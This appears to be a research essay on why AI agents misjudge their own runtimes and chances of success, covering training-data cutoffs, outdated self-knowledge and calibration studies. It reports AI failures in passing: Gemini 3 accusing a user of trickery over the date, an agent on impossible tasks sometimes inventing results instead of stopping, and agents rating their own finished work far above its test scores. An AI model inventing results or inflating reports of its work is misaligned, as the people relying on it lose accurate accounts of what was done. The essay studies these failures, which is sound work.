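| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | Both | June 9, 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | Reliable knowledge | July 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | Both | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | Unspecified | September 3, 2026 | 4 months |

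Each lag starts at the end of the cutoff month. The dates for the two 2025 models come from *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), which compiled them from developers' pages. The cutoffs for the other models come from Anthropic's pages, including *Claude Fable 5*, and from OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's release date is the day OpenAI began rolling it out.

Lags of one to four months leave little time for cleaning data, pretraining, later training and testing. One likely explanation for such short lags is that developers add recent text late in pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open model OLMo 2 in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality mix. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that the second stage moved the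 present year implied by the smallest version's verb tenses from 2021 to 2023. If Anthropic does something similar, a June 2026 cutoff is the date of the last text added, and most of the data could be much older.

### Why the stated cutoff understates the problem

People keep writing about an event for years afterwards, so training data covers the last months before its cutoff thinly. Most writing about an AI model appears after its release. Fable 5's training data ended before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April, and Opus 4.8 in May. All four came out before Fable 5, but its data can contain almost nothing the public wrote about them, and nothing about how Fable 5 itself performs. Fable 5.1's data extends to June 2026, so it can include at most three weeks of public writing about Fable 5.

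Careful measurements appear later still, if at all. In May 2026, METR listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. A developer could supply some of the missing information by training on its own documents. Anthropic does train on some text written by other models, but such text doesn't necessarily contain any information about how well or how fast those models work.

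Old text can also outweigh new text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, covering April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's versions each model predicted best.

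The RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its data were versions from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the many old pages in new web crawls and to deduplication software that misses copies with small differences, such as different citation numbers.

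How often a version of a text appears in the training data can affect a model's effective cutoff more than how recent that version is. The Pile deliberately includes three copies of the March 2020 version of Wikipedia, and models trained on it closely matched that month. A model trained without the extra copies had an earlier effective cutoff.

These results come from small models with data up to 2023, and they vary with the source of the text. News articles, unlike Wikipedia articles, usually exist in only one version, and when Cheng and colleagues tested the Pile models on New York Times articles, the effective cutoff matched the reported one. Writing about AI is probably like news in this respect. An article about GPT-4 stays online and isn't rewritten to be about GPT-5, so a model trained in 2026 may see far more text about the older system.

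Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 newer models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the event dates at which a model's scores suddenly dropped. For gpt-oss-120b, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 at September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff.

Claude Sonnet 4's scores averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its initial pretraining data may have ended in early 2023, with limited updates later. This is doubtful because, in their own results, at least eleven models from nine developers have a drop dated February 19 or 26, 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended their data in the same week. The questions may get harder from that point, or the news text available to all the developers may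 have changed.

The second drop, in December 2024, is close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. So a stated cutoff can be about right for well-covered news, and the gaps of several years in *Dated Data* may not apply to current models. But stories in the benchmark appeared in about ten news outlets on average. Far fewer people write about how long a particular agent takes to fix a bug, so a model's training data could cover a month's major news and still contain almost nothing about the agents of that time.

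### Taking the cutoff for the present

Some models have treated the end of their pretraining data as the current date. The best-known case is Gemini 3, which Google released on November 18, 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before release, and Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) describes how it repeatedly denied that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that its pretraining data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Until it could look up the date, its replies accused Karpathy of trickery.

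The same model also mistook current events for fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post by the writer of an AI newsletter, quotes a summary of the model's reasoning while it edited a nonfiction text. The summary called the text "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". A model that dismisses the date might also dismiss information in the text about newer AI systems.

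In January 2026, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, answered a question about the next year with "The current year is 2025" (Mint, *Google's AI overview says 2026 is next year. Elon Musk reacts*). According to Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also said at first that 2027 was not next year. Claude gave the correct date, January 15, 2026, right after its wrong answer, and both models then corrected themselves. Claude evidently had the date available, so a lack of information doesn't explain its first answer.

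Van Adrichem and colleagues found a possible reason for such contradictions. They gave models the sentence opening "In [year] there" and looked at the next word. A model is likely to continue with "was" if it treats the year as past, and with "is" or "will" if it treats the year as present or future. The model's implied current year is the first for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms.

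Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by about 10 months on average. It was earlier than the cutoff year in eight models, the same in four and later in one. This is consistent with training data containing little text about the last months before a cutoff.

Telling a model the date changes the year it states more easily than the year its verb tenses imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small version of OLMo 2 to expect the current year in its instructions, then gave it each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses implied that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the newer models. It always stated the given year, and its tenses implied that year 53.3% of the time.

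Most of those target years are far from the present, so the test is harder than ordinary use, where a prompt only has to move the date by a year or so. A slightly outdated verb tense also does little harm. Outdated assumptions about AI would matter more if they were just as hard to shift, but the study didn't test them.

Models also tend to date their own cutoff too early. Pęzik and colleagues list the cutoff stated by the developer for 23 of the models they tested. When asked, 17 gave an earlier date, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. The model gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, almost three years too early. That was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so the answer may come from the large amount of text about that system.

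### How much changes during the delay

The cost of old information depends on how fast its subject changes. If a measure doubles every *D* months, information about it that is *L* months old is out of date by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

METR's time horizon, which measures how long the tasks a model can complete take humans, has recently doubled about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic reported a doubling "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

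| Age of the information | Factor if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 1.4 |
| 8 months | 4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 8 | 2.8 |
| 14 months | 11 | 3.4 |

With a four-month doubling time, Fable 5.1's two-month lag leaves it out of date by a factor of only 1.4 at release. If the trend continues, the factor will reach 11 by September 2027, the earliest date Anthropic might retire the model.

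These figures assume that the model's pretraining data describes the state of AI right up to the cutoff. If most of those descriptions were a year older than the cutoff, the factor would already be 11 on the day of release. *L* should be the age of those descriptions, but developers don't publish it.

The right value for *D* is also disputed. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real work. In internal data, models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

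A lower horizon does not by itself change the calculation. If benchmark horizons go from 2 hours to 8 while real-work horizons go from 4 minutes to 16, both have quadrupled, and old information is out of date by the same factor. Slower growth would change the calculation, and Naam's second claim is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. If that horizon doubled every eight months, for example, information a year old would be off by a factor of 2.8 instead of 8.

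The evidence for slower growth covers a few months at one company, since Google published figures for only one period. Staff may also give agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and the size of that adjustment is uncertain. As evidence against slower growth, he reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of its models' capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

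METR's own estimates can't settle the question for the newest models, because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A four-month doubling time is therefore reasonable for benchmark tasks up to early 2026, but less certain for later models and everyday work.

### Doing harder tasks is not the same as working faster

The factors in the table apply to a model's time horizon, not to its runtime, which can rise or fall from one model to the next.

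GPT-6 Astra was faster than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark and slower on another. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, according to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also scored higher, at 72.6% against 65.7%. But on AgentTime's 222 tasks, Astra's median runtime was 10 minutes and Sol's was 6. A forecast that assumed Astra takes as long as Sol would be nearly twice the actual time on OSWorld 2.0, but about 60% of it for the typical AgentTime task. The two results come from different tasks and settings, so they don't show which model is faster in general.

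Part of a speed change can come from outside the model. OpenAI updated Codex at the same time and reports that Astra in the new version completes tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, 1.9 times as fast as Sol did in the existing version. Astra could not have learned about this speedup from pretraining data that ended in April.

Suppose a model's training text records that an earlier agent took 20 minutes to add a feature, and the new model writes twice as fast. If the new model does the same amount of work and spends little time on tools, it needs about 10 minutes, so a forecast of 20 minutes is twice the actual time. If it instead does three times as much work because it runs more tests and revises its code, it needs about 30 minutes, and the same forecast is too short. Old information makes a forecast less reliable, but the delay alone doesn't determine whether the forecast will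 be too long or too short.

For the hardest tasks, old text may contain no useful AI runtimes. If no earlier agent could finish a two-day project, nobody could have written down how long an agent needs for it, though the text could still include how long the project took people.

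## How models reason from the performance of earlier models

Text about older AI systems can distort a runtime forecast only if the model applies it to itself. The model would have to identify itself as a language model, recall what it read in training about how well and how fast language models work, and assume the same is true of itself. The link between such text and runtime forecasts is an inference. Neither Garikaparthi nor Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether changing what a model had read about earlier systems changed its forecasts.

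### Where the inference can fail

A model first has to connect a question about its runtime with the fact that it is an AI. Researchers have studied this kind of self-knowledge since at least 2024, when Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about their identity, abilities and circumstances. But a model can know that it is an AI and still not use that fact. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never mentioned being AI agents when they explained how long they expected to take.

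The reports a model recalls may also describe a different kind of system. Suppose its training text contains two accounts from 2024. In one, a chatbot suggests a fix for a bug in 20 seconds because it doesn't open files or run tests. In the other, an early agent works on a similar bug for 20 minutes. If the new model needs 6 minutes, a forecast based on the chatbot would be 18 times too short, and one based on the early agent would be more than 3 times too long.

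A model could also mistake a time horizon in its training text for a runtime, which would probably make its forecast too long.

Old reports of failure could lengthen forecasts too. If each attempt takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent keeps trying until one succeeds, then

$$\text{expected runtime} = \frac{t}{p}$$

If each attempt takes five minutes, an agent that succeeds 25% of the time needs 20 minutes on average, and one that succeeds 80% of the time needs 6.25. If the second agent assumed the 25% success rate of an earlier model, its forecast would be about three times the actual average, even if it knew exactly how long an attempt takes. I doubt this causes much of the error, because Lin and colleagues found that models tend to be too confident of success.

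### Outdated descriptions of AI

The available evidence that models rely on old text when they describe AI is about dates, names and tools, not speed. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave its own training cutoff as September 2021, which is the cutoff of GPT-3.5.

The simplest example of the problem is that a model may not know the names of the latest models. Anthropic starts each conversation on its website and in its apps with a system prompt, a set of instructions and facts. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 listed Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as the most recent models. Opus 4.7's training data ended in January, before Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were released. Without the list, the model would have had little basis for naming either, and might well have named an older model as the latest.

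The same prompt instructs Claude to search for a suitable tool before claiming that it can't reach a user's location, calendar, files or past conversations. The instruction suggests that false denials were a problem, but doesn't show how common they were. A model might deny having such access because its training data describes chatbots that lacked it. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's software can withhold tools until Claude searches for them, so the model may have had no sign that they existed.

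A model can describe a new tool when its session contains information about the tool. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt doesn't mention. The model gave detailed rules for using the tool and attributed them to other instructions in its session. Willison concludes that Anthropic leaves important parts of the prompt unpublished.

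It is harder to show that a model misjudges what current AI can do. Fable 5 and Sol expected human experts to do better than agents at operating a desktop computer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not time people on those tasks, so this expectation could be outdated or correct.

### How developers correct the picture

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, states that the training data is "unlikely to reflect the kind of entity each new Claude model is." It adds that Claude need not see itself through earlier ideas of AI, such as the robots of science fiction or a simple chat assistant. The passage is about Claude's nature and character, and applying it to speed is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't do so there.

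System prompts can supply facts that are too recent for the pretraining data. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in Opus 5's system prompt, which states that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released in June 2026 and that access to both was suspended until July 1. It adds that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice" and should confirm the suspension if asked.

The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) identifies the model as the newest in its family, lists the other current models and gives the model's knowledge cutoff. It contains no writing speeds or typical runtimes. The model can infer from this prompt that it is newer than the systems described in its training text, but it has to guess how much faster or slower it is.

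These facts don't reach every user of the model, because the published prompts apply to Anthropic's website and apps, not to developers who connect to the model directly. Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, the harness in which Fable 5.1 made its AgentTime forecasts. Facts in a prompt also go out of date. The April prompt lists Opus 4.7 as the most advanced model, but Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks later.

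A model might also work out that the world has changed. sphelps, in *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, asked several models to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world after their training. All of them claimed to draw conclusions from their system prompts, including conclusions about advertising in AI products. The test was informal, and sphelps had no direct evidence that the models hadn't made these claims up. If models can reason this way, an agent could notice from its tools that it differs from the chatbots it has read about, but it still couldn't work out its speed from a list of tools.

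Later training can change how a model sees itself more permanently. A developer could train it on descriptions of its abilities, or reward it for trying a tool before denying that it has one. But Anthropic warns that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how a model understands itself. In its example, a model trained always to recommend professional help with emotional topics might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Similarly, a model that learns to stop denying that it has tools might become more confident about everything, including how quickly it can finish a task.

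Correcting time estimates carries the same risk. Suppose a developer found that Sol's forecasts were about three times too long and trained its next model to give times a third as long. If that model already forecast as well as Fable 5.1, whose bias is 1.3, the correction would turn a small overestimate into a large underestimate of about 0.43 times the runtime. The correction could also become outdated after release if the provider changed the model's serving speed.

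### How much of the time error this explains

Text about earlier AI systems probably explains little of the overestimation on short tasks. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people have described chatbots answering questions within seconds, so a model that relied mainly on these descriptions should forecast short questions fairly well. Yet forecasts are furthest above the actual runtime on short questions. Reliance on human working times fits that pattern better, though the way the studies asked for forecasts may also contribute.

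Models overestimate less on long tasks, but old descriptions might still affect their forecasts there, because accounts of quick chatbots and slow agents push forecasts in opposite directions. The two errors could cancel out on average and still make the typical miss larger. Fable 5.1's forecasts are only slightly too long on average but typically miss by a factor of 2.6, which is consistent with this explanation and with many others.

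Newer training data has not clearly improved forecasts. Fable 5.1's training data is five months newer than Fable 5's, and its forecasts were much less biased. But the two results come from different rounds of the AgentTime project, which used different tasks and procedures. Sol's bias fell by nearly the same factor between those rounds, although its training data hadn't changed. The changes in tasks and procedures could therefore explain the entire difference in bias between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

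Models give similar forecasts for "you" and for "a frontier AI agent", but that doesn't show whether they reason from earlier models' performance either. A model could produce both forecasts by recalling how long earlier agents took, or by starting from a human working time and shortening it by the same factor for any AI.

Outdated assumptions about writing speed are a more promising explanation, since they could explain why models tend to overestimate how long a task will take even though they underestimate how many tokens it will need. A model could have learned to assume a slow speed from text about older models, or it could be guessing.

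### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test whether a model bases its forecasts on the performance of earlier models, researchers could have it forecast the same tasks with and without a record in the prompt of its own generation's speed and success. The record should cover similar tasks, but not the same ones, so that the model can't copy an answer. Researchers should collect the forecasts in separate sessions and time several natural runs of each task.

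If the record improved the forecasts, that would show that the model had lacked the information. It wouldn't show what the model had based its earlier forecasts on, because accurate runtimes should help whether those forecasts came from human work, earlier AI or a guess. Testing more versions of the prompt could help distinguish these possibilities.

| Added to the prompt | Expected change if forecasts come from text about earlier AI | Expected change if they come from human working times |
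|---|---|---|
| Runtimes of the model's own generation | Large | Large |
| Runtimes of an earlier generation, labelled as such | Small | Large |
| Success rates of current models, without any durations | Shorter, if the model was allowing for failures | Small |

The earlier generation's runtimes are the most informative addition. They should make little difference to a model that already bases its estimates on them, but should give a new starting point to one that relies on human times. The researchers would need tasks on which the earlier runtimes differ clearly from human times. A further version could give only the model's writing speed in tokens per second. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko propose testing whether this information, or much faster generation, improves agents' estimates.

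A model's forecasts might shift towards any number in the prompt, even an irrelevant one. Researchers could check for this by presenting the same figures as the lengths of unrelated events, such as meetings. If the forecasts moved just as far, the model would be reacting to the numbers and not learning about its speed.

The model also has to decide how much weight the record deserves. If it gives a weight *w* to its old estimate and the rest to the record, and combines them on a logarithmic scale, then

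$$\text{forecast} = (\text{old estimate})^{w} \times (\text{recorded runtime})^{1-w}$$

Suppose the old estimate is 40 minutes and the recorded runtime is 10. Averaging them on a log scale with equal weights gives a forecast of 20 minutes, while a weight of 0.1 on the old estimate gives about 11.5. An ideal forecaster would put more weight on the record if it covered many runs with similar runtimes, so the prompt should state how many runs the record covers and how much their runtimes vary.

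Models don't always use that kind of information. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) tested six models on 200 artificial tasks, with prompts that stated how precise the task description was. The models used the stated precision mainly when reasoning was enabled. Researchers should run the forecasting experiment with reasoning on and off where possible. Otherwise, when a model doesn't use the record, they could wrongly conclude that the record was irrelevant.

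A more direct but more expensive experiment would change a model's pretraining data. Researchers could continue pretraining two copies of an open model, one on text about agents from 2024 and the other on similar text from 2026, then give both the same later training. Text added late in pretraining can have a clear effect, as the second stage of OLMo 2's pretraining did on the model's implied current year. The researchers would have to time both copies on every task, because the new text might also change how the copies do the tasks. If the copies took equally long but made different forecasts, the text about agents would be the likely cause.

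## Whether models can predict their own success

A model's chance of solving a task affects how long the run will take. An agent that can't solve a task may give up after a few minutes or try one fix after another for hours. If the chance of success is *p*, then

$$\text{expected runtime} = p\,T_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,T_{\text{failure}}$$

Suppose successful runs take 10 minutes, and a model estimates its chance of success at 70% when the actual chance is 35%. Even with exact figures for how long successful and failed runs take, its forecast of the run time will usually be wrong.

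| Length of a failed run | Forecast at 70% | True average at 35% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 7.9 min | 5.5 min | 1.4 |
| 10 minutes | 10 min | 10 min | 1 |
| 60 minutes | 25 min | 42.5 min | 0.6 |

If a model overestimates its chance of success, its runtime forecast will be too long when failed runs end sooner than successful ones, and too short when they take longer. Bai and colleagues found that failure tends to make runs longer, so overconfidence should usually shorten forecasts and is unlikely to explain why most of them are too long.

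An agent may also keep working after it has found out that it can't succeed, so an accurate prediction of failure shortens a run only if the agent acts on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks that they had made impossible, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it abandoned the task, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26 of those. The other 28 can include cases where it stopped but gave the wrong reason, so it didn't necessarily keep working in all of them.

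### Overconfidence and discrimination

Overconfidence is the average chance of success that a model states, minus its actual success rate. Discrimination is how well the stated chances separate tasks the model will solve from those it won't. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

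Suppose three models each solve the first two of four tasks and fail the other two.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (solved) | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Task 2 (solved) | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Task 3 (failed) | 85% | 80% | 50% |
| Task 4 (failed) | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 37.5 points | 25 points | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Model Y scores 0.75 because it rated the solved task higher in three of the four possible pairs. Model X is the most overconfident, but a user who gave it only tasks that it rated at 90% or more would never see it fail. Model Z isn't overconfident at all, but its answers don't help a user choose tasks. The two measures closely resemble bias and slope for runtime forecasts.

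Early work on this question studied predictions about single answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that larger models gave accurate probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before proposing one. The models did this well, and the ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, though their probabilities were less accurate there. Agents face a harder prediction because their success depends on a long series of actions and on what their tools return.

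### Single coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models can predict their success before and during a task. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each task in one attempt, and separately attempted it. The researchers turned reasoning off in models that had it, because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

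Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt described failure after a prediction of success as "a very costly mistake". Most models were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better than weaker ones at making this distinction or avoiding overconfidence.

Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable, and discrimination seemed to improve, though most of them still discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models. A drop in overconfidence is weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because a model that solves more tasks becomes less overconfident even if it keeps predicting the same chances of success. Better discrimination is stronger evidence, because solving more tasks doesn't by itself make a model's predictions better at separating successes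 from failures.

### Learning from costly failures

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine paid coding jobs in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each job, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The prompt included its earlier jobs, decisions and results, along with an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

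The jobs came from 271 BigCodeBench tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. There were 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable jobs. Two later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had slightly different sets of tasks. Since half of all jobs were solvable, the average profit per job is

$$\text{profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{\text{solvable}} - a_{\text{unsolvable}})$$

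where each *a* is the share of that kind of job that the model accepts. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. A perfect predictor earns 50 cents per job, and a model that accepts 70% of the solvable jobs and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents. A model with no discrimination accepts the same share of both and earns nothing, however cautious it becomes.

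The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth job than on the first. By the fifth offer, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs, which is the right share. It was no better at telling which jobs it would succeed at, but it had some of that ability from the start and began to profit from it once it turned down the jobs it rated lower. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior, and its profit stayed near zero.

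Every model remained overconfident. The average stated chance of success stayed above 50% even after results from eight jobs. The models' decisions mostly agreed with their stated chances, so bad decisions came mainly from overestimating those chances, not from ignoring them. The models were also risk-averse, which explains why a modest drop in confidence led some of them to decline many more jobs.

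The published paper's abstract attributes the better decisions to reduced overconfidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, an earlier version, says that most models reduced their overconfidence only slightly, while several earned more by becoming more risk-averse. The detailed results fit the earlier wording better. The experiment probably also makes telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones look easier than it is, because it leaves out tasks that some models solved and others failed, which are likely the hardest to predict.

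Similarly, a record of past runs might shorten all of a model's runtime forecasts without helping it tell long tasks from short ones.

### Predictions during and after a run

Barkan and colleagues expected agents to predict their own success better once they had started work. They tested this with ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two, on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work.

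All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. After submitting, four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at distinguishing the tasks they solved from the ones they failed than they had been after the first call. The Sonnet models also got better at this at first, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps they distinguished the two less well than they had at the start. Several of them recovered when asked to review the submitted work. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

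The prompt may have encouraged some of this optimism by stating that 70 calls were more than the task strictly needed. But it also stated that the task might be impossible and that the agent would be judged on the accuracy of its estimates.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software jobs that require changes to about four files on average. A separate session of the same model, which could read the code but not run tests, estimated the agent's chance of success.

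| Average stated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the run, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

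The figures in the first and sixth rows are the actual success rate plus the overconfidence that the paper reports.

Before the run and in the ordinary review after it, the models' average stated chance of success was 2 to 4.5 times the actual success rate. During the run, their confidence fell, and Opus 4.5 became too pessimistic. Confidence fell by nearly the same amount whether the run later succeeded or failed, so the drop gave little warning of failure. Confidence then jumped when the model saw a finished solution. In one task, the model estimated a 45% chance before the run and correctly warned that the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a plausible solution that had failed.

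AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 before the run and from 0.51 to 0.58 in the ordinary review. With only 100 tasks, none of these scores is clearly better than guessing. They don't contradict the better-than-chance results on BigCodeBench, which had more than ten times as many tasks.

The Sonnet models grew more confident during a run, whereas the models in the newer study grew less confident. This difference may come from how the researchers questioned the models. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent in the middle of its own work. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate session inspect an unfinished run, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion, and unfinished work can easily look worse than it is. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause is still unclear.

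Telling the model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for correct and incorrect solutions. A standard statistical rescaling of the ordinary estimates brought them closer to the true success rates than the bug search did. Because the ordinary estimates barely differed between successes and failures, the rescaled ones are probably near 35% for almost every task, much like Model Z's constant 50%.

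### How agents score their own work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild programs from ProgramBench and then score themselves from 0 to 100. They compared each score with the percentage of hidden tests that the program passed. A program can pass most of its tests without being a complete success, so the scores are estimates of quality rather than of the chance of solving the task.

| Agent | When it scored itself | Average actual score | Result |
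|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | At the end of the run, as the original prompt required | 65.1% | About 20 points too high |
| GPT-5.5 | At the end of the run, as the original prompt required | 60.5% | About 20 points too high |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | In a separate message after the run | 82.0% | Consistently too high |
| Opus 5 | In a separate message after the run | 96.8% | Mostly too low, typically by more than 10 points |

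The timing and wording of the question could explain some of the difference between the first two agents and the last two. But they can't explain why Sol overrated itself and Opus 5 underrated itself, because both answered the same question at the same point.

Opus 5's low self-scores are weaker evidence of pessimism than they seem. An agent that passes 96.8% of the tests on average can overrate itself by only about 3 points on average, but it can underrate itself by much more. Opus 5 gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Opus 4.8's average self-score was also about 85%, judging by its actual average and the size of its error. If both models usually rate themselves in the eighties, Opus 4.8 will look overconfident and Opus 5 underconfident because Opus 5 passes more tests.

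The scores that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave themselves had little relation to how well each run went. Sol sometimes gave itself more than 90% for a program that passed fewer than half the tests. On php-src, the PHP language's source code, Sol and Opus 5 both reported that the work had gone badly, but estimated their scores at about 70% when the actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

### What training on outcomes can teach

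Models may be overconfident because nothing in their training rewarded them for stating accurate chances. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to do this in simulated household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. At each step, the model stated a chance of success *c*. Once the outcome was known, the training gave that step a reward based on

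$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns only 0.43, so the model does best by stating the true chance.

On recorded runs, AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58 before training, depending on the setting, and between 0.68 and 0.85 afterwards. Some of that gain has little to do with self-knowledge. A simple rule using only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86, probably because late steps mostly belong to failing runs. After Hathidara removed the effect of step number and output length, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81.

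When the model trained on live household tasks, the average gap between its stated chance of success and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Mistakes that can't be foreseen limit runtime forecasts in much the same way.

The model had 7 billion parameters and its confidence started close to chance, so the frontier models might gain less. But the result suggests that the tasks contain usable signs of difficulty that a model without this training fails to reflect in its estimates of its own success.

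### Whether old text should make models pessimistic

Most of the evidence suggests that models overestimate how often they will succeed. If text about older and weaker AI systems shaped their predictions about themselves, they should underestimate it instead.

Old text could still lower an overconfident model's predictions if another cause raises them more. A model that predicts a 70% success rate and succeeds 35% of the time might have predicted 80% if its training text had described only recent agents. The gap between predicted and actual success reflects the combined effect of these causes, and only an experiment that changes the training text could separate them.

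A model might also be pessimistic about AI's abilities in general, or about large projects, but optimistic about its current task. Similarly, *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of predictions about personal goals, found that people are more optimistic about their own plans than observers are. A model could have been trained on many accounts of agents failing at long software projects, yet rate its chances highly on a particular project because it can list steps that ought to work.

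The available results show little sign that models are pessimistic about large projects. Three of the four agents overrated their work on rebuilding a program from scratch, which is a large project, though they rated it afterwards and nobody asked them beforehand how likely they were to succeed. The runtime forecasts don't fit well with pessimism either, because they are closest to the actual runtime on the longest tasks, where pessimism should distort them most.

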